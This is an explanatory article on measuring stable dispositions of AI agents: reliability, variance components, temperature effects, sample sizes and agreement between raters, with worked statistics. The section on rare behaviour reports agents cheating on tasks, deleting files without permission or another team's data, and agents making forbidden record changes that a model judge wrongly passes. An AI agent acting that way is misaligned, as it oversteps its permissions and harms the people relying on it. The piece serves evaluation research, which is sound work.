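# Reliability and statistical power in measuring stable dispositions of AI agents

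## What has to be shown before a behaviour counts as a stable trait

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It can run code, search files or move blocks in a simulated world, taking many steps without human input. People who use several agents often feel that each behaves in its own way. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites users who find some agents more cautious, wordier or readier to push back than others. Researchers have begun to check these impressions against what agents do, using methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures differences between people. This matters to anyone who tests an agent in one place and relies on it in another, because finding that an agent is cautious in ten tests is useful only if it is also cautious in the next job. Many tests assume that it will be. *Are Language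 Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) traces many moral benchmarks to the assumption that a language model has stable values or character traits.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave language models a handful of simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and asked them to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model can measure any block as many times as it chooses, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. One reading of an 8-centimetre block is therefore typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of sixteen readings by about 0.2. Suppose one agent measures each block once before building, and another measures each block sixteen times. Is the second agent more careful by disposition?

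A difference between two agents on a single attempt may reflect a stable trait, but it could have other explanations. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the result might reverse on the next attempt. The task may also matter. Everitt and colleagues found that models took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the size of this reduction may differ between models. The difference may also come from the software around the model. If only one agent's instructions mention that the readings are noisy, or if only one agent has to stop after twenty steps, the difference may have nothing to do with the models.

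Telling these explanations apart requires some definitions. A model here is one fixed set of trained weights, such as a dated release. The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop of actions, and the agent is the model together with its scaffold. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. A trait is a lasting tendency that distinguishes models from one another and shows up across different tasks. So the extra readings are a sign of a trait if they recur when the same agent tries again, and if the same model also checks more than others do in tasks unrelated to blocks, whatever its scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) defines a model more narrowly, counting the same weights at two reasoning-effort settings as two models. That seems sensible for a trait like this one, since a setting that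 increases thinking may well increase measuring too.

### The parts of a score

Each of the explanations above corresponds to a term in a sum:

score = task mean + model effect + model-by-task effect + model-by-scaffold effect + run noise + scoring error

The task mean is what the average model does on a task, such as taking five readings per block. The model effect, which is what a trait claim is about, is how far one model departs from that average across all the tasks and scaffolds the claim is meant to cover. The model-by-task effect is a further departure that appears on one task only, and the model-by-scaffold effect is a further departure that appears in one scaffold only. Run noise is the variation between repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. Scoring error enters when a person or another language model turns the run into a number. It is close to zero for a count of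 measurements and can be large for a judgement such as "this transcript shows good planning".

A scaffold can also raise or lower every model's score by the same amount. If all the models run in that scaffold, the shift can be included in the task mean without harm, because a condition that moves every model equally doesn't change their order, as Hardy and colleagues point out. The shift becomes a problem when different models run in different scaffolds, as they mostly do on public leaderboards. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. For most of those models, no statistical analysis can separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's.

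In a core set of ten models crossed with ten scaffolds, Bulut attributed 81% of the variance in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing. The intervals are wide (54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold). The pairing effect is small on average but easy to see in single cases. With a scaffold from the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, solving 53% of problems, while GPT-4o had one of its worst, solving 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. These shares are for ability and may not hold for a disposition like caution. There is some reason to expect the scaffold to matter more for caution, since its instructions often specify how careful the model should be.

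Over many models each term has a variance, the average squared size of its departures, and if the terms are independent the variances add up. An invented example shows what follows. Let the scores on a task have a total variance of 10, made up of 4 for the model effect, 3 for model-by-task, 1 for model-by-scaffold, 1.5 for run noise and 0.5 for scoring error. The correlation between two sets of scores is then the variance they share divided by the total:

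- The same agents do the same task twice. Everything except noise and scoring error repeats, so the correlation is (4 + 3 + 1) / 10 = 0.80.
- The same agents do two different tasks. The model-by-task part no longer repeats, and the correlation is (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.50.
- The same models do two different tasks in two different scaffolds. Only the model effect repeats, which leaves 4 / 10 = 0.40.

A researcher who ran only the repeat test would correctly report a stability of 0.80 for these agents, but that is twice as large as the value that bears on the trait. The 0.50 is also slightly too high, because when a study uses only one scaffold, the effects of that scaffold on a particular model recur from task to task and look just like a trait.

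Reliability is the share of the differences between measured scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. The example shows that a test's reliability depends on the claim being made. If the claim is that these agents differ on this task, the model-by-task effect is part of what is being measured, and the reliability of a single run is 0.80. If the claim is that these models differ in general, the same effect counts as error, and the reliability is 0.40. Across 22 agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models.

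A score is valid if it measures what researchers say it measures, and even a perfectly reliable score may not be valid. Everitt and colleagues raise this worry about their own use of a count of readings to measure care. A language model that has just written the same command several times can fall into a loop and keep writing it. Such a model would take many readings on every run, so its count would be reliable, but it would reflect habit rather than deliberation.

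A study can also miss a trait that exists. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. A comparison of four models on two tasks may find nothing because it had little power, in which case the result is very weak evidence that the trait is absent.

### Three hypotheses and the correlations they predict

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each do three jobs in the same scaffold, with enough repeats that run noise averages out. The score is the number of checks a model makes before it commits itself. The numbers are again invented. The first table shows a real model effect, with A making two more checks than average on every job and C making two fewer.

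| Model | Blocks | Code repair | Travel booking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |

In the next table there is no model effect at all, only a model-by-task effect of the same size.

| Model | Blocks | Code repair | Travel booking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

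Each column holds the same three numbers in both tables. Someone who tested the models only on blocks would find A at 5 and the others at 3 and 1 on every repetition, and could not tell which table the results came from. The tables differ only in how the columns relate to each other. Every pair of tasks correlates perfectly across the models in the table with a real model effect, and at −0.5 in the table without one. The second figure is negative only because the example gives every model the same average over just three tasks, so a model that is above its average on one task must be below it on another. With tasks drawn from a large pool, the expected correlation is zero.

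The tables illustrate two of the three hypotheses that a study of traits has to tell apart. The third is that the models do not differ at all. In that case, the ranking of the models in one batch of runs will not recur in the next, and correlations will scatter around zero whether the tasks are the same or different. If the models differ only task by task, correlations will be high when a task is repeated but near zero between different tasks. If they differ in a general way, correlations will be positive both when a task is repeated and between different tasks, even when the tasks have little in common on the surface.

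Zhao and colleagues filter candidate behaviours with three checks. A behaviour fails the stability check if it rests on a handful of runs, the consistency check if it separates models on only some tasks, and the discriminability check if models barely differ on it.

How models behave on one code-repair task may correlate well with how they behave on another, but not with how they behave when booking a trip. A study that used only coding tasks would then find high consistency, which would be evidence only of a disposition in coding. Most behaviours probably have both a model effect, which holds across tasks, and a model-by-task effect, which varies with the task, so the question is how large the first is compared with the second. Psychologists argued for decades over the same question about people and situations.

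### The dispute over human traits

The early evidence was discouraging. Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp and kept daily records of behaviour that should reflect extraversion, such as how much of the time a boy talked at meals. The average correlation between situations, published in 1929, was about 0.14. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to switch to social psychology.

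Walter Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, gathered several decades of such findings. It coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for "the correlation between .20 and .30 which is found persistently" when researchers compare a trait score from a questionnaire with a measure of some other kind (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). This figure measures how well questionnaires predict behaviour. In the debate that followed, people also used it for the low correlations between behaviour in one situation and another. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, uses it for both, and gives the critics' claim as correlations that seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40. The higher limit came from Richard Nisbett in 1980.

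The book established that a person's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicts how they will behave, compared with other people, in a different one. It did not establish that people lack stable differences, though many read it that way. A correlation of 0.30 is also stronger than it sounds. Funder notes that correlations between 0.30 and 0.40 are enough to predict a yes-or-no outcome correctly 65% to 70% of the time, and that some of the best-known demonstrations that situations strongly influence behaviour have effects of about the same size.

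Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), accepting the low correlations but disputing their meaning. One act on one occasion is a poor sample of a person, much as one question makes a poor exam. In four studies, Epstein averaged people's feelings and behaviour over more and more occasions, and the averages became highly stable for both objective behaviour and self-ratings. Averaging should have this effect. If single occasions correlate at 0.30 and their errors are independent, averages over ten occasions correlate at about 0.81. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) sampled 3,512 occasions from the lives of 42 people and also found that average levels were consistent while single responses rarely were.

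Epstein had shown that people differ dependably on the whole. The correlation between one situation and another remained as low as before, because averaging improves the forecast of an average but not of a single act. The result also depends heavily on what is averaged. In the invented example above, averaging more runs of the same task would push the repeat correlation from 0.80 towards 1, but the correlation between two different tasks could never exceed 5/8, or about 0.63, because the model-by-task effect averages out only when the tasks vary. In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake found a similar pattern among college students, whose conscientious behaviour was stable over the semester within one type of situation but varied widely from one type to another.

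So the two sides could agree on most of the numbers, but they still disagreed about the variation between situations, which Epstein's method averages out as noise and Mischel regards as part of personality. At a later summer camp, Mischel and colleagues observed that one child was unusually aggressive when peers came up to play and unusually mild when an adult gave a warning, while another child showed the reverse. The two children could have the same average level of aggression. When such an if-then pattern recurs week after week, it is not due to chance, and Mischel calls it a behavioural signature. In the terms used here, a signature is a set of stable model-by-task effects, which averaging across tasks removes.

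Funder, who holds that the debate is over and that traits are "real and important", doubts that signatures add much. Funder cites an analysis that put the stability of general dispositions at around 0.80 and of signatures at around 0.30. General dispositions therefore seem more stable in people, but the comparison puts signatures at a disadvantage because they are what remains after the general disposition is subtracted, and such remainders are hard to measure.

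None of this automatically applies to AI agents, but researchers have already applied the old number to them. Zhao and colleagues, who cite both Epstein and Mischel, keep a behaviour as a candidate trait when its average correlation between tasks reaches 0.3, the level critics once cited as a sign that traits matter little. They compute the correlation from averages over many runs, which makes the threshold easier to reach than it would be with single runs.

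### Consistency without a single cause

If the same models check more than others across unrelated tasks and several scaffolds, and do so again on a retest, that is a trait by the definition above. But correlations between tasks do not prove that the checking is caused by a latent variable, such as caution, that the models have in different amounts. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from the scores it is supposed to cause.

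Scores on different tasks can correlate as if one trait produced them even when no such trait exists, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose training leaves each AI model with many small, unrelated habits, such as rereading instructions or listing files before opening one, and being strong in one habit doesn't make a model strong in the others. If each task calls on a random half of the habits, any two tasks will share about half of their habits, and scores on them will correlate at about 0.5. With hundreds of habits, nearly every pair of tasks will correlate at close to that value. An analysis that looks for one underlying variable will seem to find one and will fit the data very well, although the example contains no such variable. Mischel reports a related result from computer simulations of personality as a network of linked beliefs, goals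 and feelings. The networks produced stable differences in average behaviour and stable if-then patterns, though no part of them was a trait.

A behaviour may also have a single cause other than the trait being measured. Models that write more may check more simply because they do more of everything, and models that are good at arithmetic may need fewer readings. Everitt and colleagues, who report that goal-directedness is relatively consistent across tasks, try to control for ability by comparing each model's result with what its measured skills would have allowed. This comparison does not rule out other explanations, such as length.

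A buyer who wants an agent that double-checks needs the tendency to hold up on the buyer's own tasks, but doesn't need to know what causes it. The cause matters to someone who hopes to train caution into a model, or to infer from a block-stacking test how it will behave with access to a bank account. Funder proposes prediction as the test for people. If personality is a hidden construct, understanding it should make it possible to forecast behaviour in new and unique situations. Models can be tested more directly, because a researcher can retrain one to check more on a single task and then see whether it also checks more on tasks that were not used in the training.

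## How many runs each task needs

Run noise affects comparisons between two models and between one model before and after retraining. Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces it. But repeats cost money, and beyond some number they add very little precision, because they don't reduce the differences between tasks. Four or five runs per task may be enough for a behaviour that varies on a scale, such as the number of measurements an agent takes, but a rare yes-or-no behaviour can need more than a hundred.

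### How two identical runs come apart

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Before converting the scores to probabilities, the software divides them by the temperature, so a lower temperature widens the gaps between them. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

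Two runs at temperature 0 should be identical, but they often aren't. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests that arrive together. The effect on token scores is tiny and changes which token is chosen only when the top two are almost tied, but a long run will include some near-ties.

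The environment also adds variation, since a search engine may return different pages or a tool may respond slowly. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure.

A single different token can change the outcome of a run, because the model chooses each token based on everything it has written so far. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Both runs were at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched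 a whole directory and solved the task.

One pair of runs can't establish that the choice of verb caused the failure. That would require restarting the agent many times from each wording and comparing the success rates. The verb could plausibly have caused it, though, because a different first search returns different information, and every later step builds on that information. These splits also come early. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at its usual temperature of 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it.

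### Sixty thousand runs on one benchmark

The Django runs come from an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that Bulut also analysed. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with public weights: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with further training on coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote, nano-agent, and the richer R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model. The six resulting agents each tried every problem ten times at the model's usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0. The 60,000 runs used about 25.6 billion tokens.

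The table gives the percentage of problems solved. A sweep is one run on each of the 500 problems. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across ten sweeps.

| Model (usual temperature) | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
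| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Most published scores for coding agents come from a single sweep. In this experiment, the best and worst of ten sweeps by the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a published improvement of two or three points may be luck. The standard deviation measures this variation better than the range does, because the range grows with the number of sweeps. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points should produce a range of about 4.6 points.

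A standard deviation of 1.5 points is roughly what chance would produce if task outcomes were independent. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the outcome of one run has a variance of p(1 − p). With 500 independent tasks, the variance of the overall score is the average p(1 − p) divided by 500, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solves 34.4% of problems, so its standard deviation would be 2.1 points if all the problems were equally hard. The true figure must be lower because the problems vary in difficulty, and those the agent almost always or almost never solves add little noise.

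The experiment's results are enough to calculate how much lower. In five attempts, this agent solved 52.9% of the problems at least once and 15.5% every time, which leaves 37.4% with mixed results. If p is the agent's chance of solving a given problem, the probability of a mixed result in five attempts is 5q(1 − q), where q = p(1 − p). Since q cannot exceed 0.25, the average q must lie between 0.081 and 0.100, and chance alone should give a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points. The observed value was 1.5. The same calculation for Devstral-2 in nano-agent gives 1.1 to 1.2, and the observed value was 1.1.

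This agreement suggests that no large problem, such as a server fault, affected whole sweeps at once, because that would have pushed the observed values well above the predicted ones. It also allows a rough forecast for smaller studies. With an average q of 0.1, the noise in a single sweep is about 4.5 points for 50 tasks and about 7 points for 20.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect noise to grow as tasks get longer, since early differences have more time to build up. For a pass-or-fail score, the variance of each result, p(1 − p), is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of the success rate over 500 independent tasks can't exceed about 2.2 percentage points. A count, such as how many times an agent measured a block, has no such limit, so their concern may apply more strongly to measures of disposition than to the success rates they studied.

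They also calculate how many sweeps a comparison needs. For a true difference of Δ between two agents and a standard deviation of σ, the number of sweeps per agent is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 sweeps per agent, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, and 11 of the 12 sets of ten sweeps were consistent with that, although ten values are too few for a strict test.

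### Temperature changes the behaviour itself

For a study of dispositions, the most important row in the table may be DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, which solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Its score fell even more in R2E-Gym, by 15 points. Qwen3-32B and Devstral-2 hardly changed, but Devstral-2's temperature dropped only slightly, from its usual 0.2.

Changing the temperature can reverse a ranking. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at their usual temperatures but loses by 3.1 points at temperature 0. The standard error from run noise on the second difference is only about 0.7 points, so run noise doesn't explain the reversal. A researcher who set the temperature to 0 to reduce variation between runs would rank the two models wrongly for anyone who uses them at their usual temperatures.

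Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that some randomness helps DeepSWE-preview find solutions. Always choosing the most likely token may also make the model more prone to loops. Everitt and colleagues worried that loops affected their count of block measurements. If so, a lower temperature would raise that count and make the model look more careful.

Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the noise either. The standard deviation stayed the same or rose for all six agents. The increases may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten sweeps is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

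*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why lowering the temperature to reduce noise between repeats would be of little use. If a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, temperature 0 turns every probability above a half into 1 and every one below a half into 0. This removes the noise between repeats but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. More repeats could have averaged out the noise, but they can't reduce the variance between questions. The average score can also change. If the probabilities run evenly from 1/3 to 1, the model scores 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

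The same rounding would distort the measurement of a disposition. An agent that double-checks on 60% of occasions and one that does so on 95% might both double-check every time at temperature 0, which would hide the difference between them. Temperature should therefore be part of the agent's description, as reasoning effort is for Hardy and colleagues. A study should use the temperature at which people will run the agent, and a claim that a trait holds at any temperature requires tests at several temperatures.

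### When extra runs stop helping

Suppose an agent does T tasks R times each. Let B be the variance between tasks, meaning how much the agent's true average differs from one task to the next, and let W be the variance between repeated runs of the same task. The variance of the agent's overall mean is then

B / T + W / (T × R)

Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both. The first term matters only if the claim extends beyond the tasks tested. If the claim covers only the 500 problems tested, DeepSWE-preview's score in R2E-Gym has a standard error of 1.5 points after one sweep and 0.5 after ten. If the claim covers software problems in general, the standard error is 2.1 points after one sweep and 1.6 after ten, and no number of sweeps would bring it below about 1.5.

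Trait claims are nearly always of the general kind. They treat the tasks as a sample from a much larger pool, and repeated runs of one task are then a cluster of related observations instead of independent ones. The intraclass correlation, B / (B + W), is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. With m runs in each cluster, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor known as the design effect:

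design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. With 100 tasks, ten runs each, and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. The table shows how many independent runs each task is equivalent to as the number of repeats increases.

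| Intraclass correlation | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Miller's rule is to stop adding runs once W / R is much smaller than B, because further runs then have little effect. For the evenly spread questions described above, W is twice B, so compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the mean by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

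Real agents seem to fall in the middle and lower rows of the table. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions need reasoning, calculation or tools, and FRAMES questions need facts from several documents. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on a sample of 50 FRAMES questions. GPT-4o had the lowest value, on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the same questions correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.63.

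That last result shows how misleading it can be to treat all runs as independent. The hardest level has 26 questions, so 64 runs on each make 1,664 runs. Mustahsan and colleagues give a standard error formula that assumes independence, and it yields 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5. But the design effect here is about 41, so the 1,664 runs are equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and the standard error is nearer 8 points. The paper's own variance formula, given above, leads to the larger figure.

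Researchers don't have to know the intraclass correlation in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the dependence from the data:

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the total number of scores, s̄ is their mean, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores in the same cluster. If two runs on a task both score above the mean, or both below it, the product of their deviations from the mean is positive and the standard error grows. If the runs on a task are unrelated, these products tend to cancel and the ordinary standard error is about right.

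Miller applied this to benchmarks with related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. By the design effect formula, that corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the ratio was 3.05. When every task has the same number of repeated runs, a simple alternative is to average the runs on each task and compute an ordinary standard error from those averages. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software that handles clusters by resampling them whole.

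A high intraclass correlation means that one run is a fair guide to how the agent does on that task, but also that repeat runs add less information and the result depends heavily on which tasks the researcher chose. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises as well. This doesn't follow, because whether a gain is real depends on its size relative to its standard error, and with a fixed number of tasks and runs, a higher intraclass correlation usually makes that error larger. A high value also isn't evidence of a trait, because these figures describe differences between tasks for one agent, not between models.

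Comparing models on the same tasks makes repeats somewhat more useful. Some tasks are hard for every model, and this part of B cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task, leaving the model-by-task effect and the noise. If the two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5 across tasks, using the same tasks halves the variance of the difference.

In the invented example with a total variance of 10, averaging two runs of each task raises the correlation between different tasks from 0.50 to 0.56. Five runs raise it to 0.60 and ten to 0.61, close to the limit of 5/8 (0.625). More than about five runs per task would be hard to justify in this example.

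### Rare behaviour

The calculation is different for something an agent seldom does, such as deleting a file without permission. If an agent never does it in 30 runs, a true rate of nearly 10% is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. At a rate of 9.5%, the probability of 30 clean runs is 0.905 to the power of 30, or about 5%. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates this upper limit, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

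This assumes that the runs are independent. If the 30 runs are instead five runs on each of six tasks, and the agent always deletes files on some kinds of task and never on others, the repeats add no information. Six tasks without a deletion are then consistent with a deletion rate as high as 39%. Most behaviours probably fall somewhere between full independence and complete dependence on the task.

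Comparing two low rates takes even more runs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

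For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs per model that gives 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For cheating rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, the formula gives about 340 runs per model. With that many runs, we would expect about 3 cases of cheating from one model and 14 from the other. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when there are so few cases, and a standard correction raises the number to about 400. The next table applies the uncorrected formula to GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models.

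| Model | Cheating rate | Independent runs per model to tell it from 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | about 16,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | about 340 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | about 125 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | about 40 |

Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model across 25 scenarios. The total is probably somewhat higher, because with exactly 125 runs every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, and 4.1% is not. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width expected from 140 independent runs.

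With 140 independent runs per model, a comparison would detect the difference between true cheating rates of 0.8% and 4.1% only about 43% of the time. If two models were equally honest, chance would produce a gap as large as one case of cheating in 140 runs against six in 140 about one time in eight. So the test can't rank the best few models with any confidence, though it can separate them from the worst. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would be far larger than chance could plausibly explain even if each scenario counted as a single observation.

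If the claim is about cheating in general, clustering the runs in 25 scenarios makes the closer comparisons even harder. Repeats cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of scenarios divided by the intraclass correlation. An effective sample size of 340 with 25 scenarios would require an intraclass correlation below about 0.07. At 0.05, the comparison would take about 1,000 runs per model, or 40 per scenario. At the intraclass correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues found for correct answers, no number of repeats would be enough, though cheating may depend less on the task than success does. Comparing the models scenario by scenario would recover some of the lost power if both tend to cheat in the same scenarios.

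A trait study has to place many models on a scale for each task, not just compare two. Suppose that models cheat on a task at an average rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. The variance between models is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the average variance within a model is 0.0875. A single run then has a reliability of about 0.03 for telling the models apart, and reaching 0.80 takes 140 runs per model. For a behaviour with an average rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points between models, 21 runs per model would be enough for the same reliability. Where the behaviour allows it, recording a count or an amount instead of a yes or no can reduce these numbers considerably.

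## How reliable the scoring is

Two readers of the same transcript may disagree about whether it shows good planning or too much caution. Random scoring errors make differences between models harder to detect, but averaging more ratings reduces these errors. Averaging doesn't help when the same error recurs. For example, a scorer who always favours long answers will give wordy models high marks for planning on every run, which will look like a stable trait.

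### Four kinds of score

The easiest method is to ask the model about itself. The researcher presents a statement, such as that the model tends to give more background than users ask for, and the model rates its agreement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5. The rating may reflect how the model was trained to describe itself, and it may change with the wording or order of the statements.

Human raters can score what the model did, but they are expensive and often disagree. A model judge is a language model that scores transcripts according to written instructions. It is cheap and usually gives the same transcript the same score when it is run again, but model judges tend to favour long answers and answers they generated themselves.

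A direct count, such as the number of words in a reply, has almost no random error, but it can measure the wrong thing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, used a program to count phrases that signal refusal, expecting guarded models to use more of them. Across the 25 models, the count correlated at −0.42 with human ratings of guardedness. Contreras suspects that the program was picking up polite deflections, and did not use the measure.

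### Agreement beyond chance

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which they could change an airline's or a shop's records. Two people independently judged 120 of the conversations. They agreed on whether the agent had complied with company policy in 89 of these (74%), and on whether it had been right to change the records or leave them alone in 90 (75%). Some of this agreement is luck. Two raters who each passed three quarters of the conversations at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average (0.75² + 0.25²).

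Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Im reports a kappa of 0.31 for policy and 0.48 for the decision about the records. By the formula, chance agreement was about 63% for policy and 52% for the records, so agreement beyond chance was quite different even though the raw percentages were nearly equal. The policy figure is also the better of two attempts, because the annotators had already met once to align their criteria.

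For ratings on a scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation, here the share of the variance in ratings that lies between the rated responses rather than between tasks. If a single rating has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55 for single human ratings of how models interpreted people's remarks. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, averaging the ratings of two raters raises it to 0.67, and averaging those of four raises it to 0.80.

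The 151 people who rated model behaviour for Contreras agreed much less. Even for the average rating of each response, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness. With about three ratings per response, this implies roughly 0.07 to 0.20 for a single rating. A trait study can tolerate such low values to some extent because it averages many responses from each model.

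### Judges that agree with themselves

Im also had a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, assess every conversation twice, and the two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. The benchmark's own scoring method compares the agent's actions and the final records with the correct ones, and the judge agreed with it on only 56.2% of conversations.

The contrast is sharper after correcting for chance agreement with kappa. The judge passed about 96% of conversations, so two of its verdicts would match about 90% of the time by chance. Its agreement with itself corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8, and its agreement with the benchmark's scoring to about 0.07, which is hardly better than chance.

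The human verdicts suggest that the judge made most of the errors. Im estimates that it wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%, counting only whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The judge passed all 11 of the 120 conversations in which the annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules.

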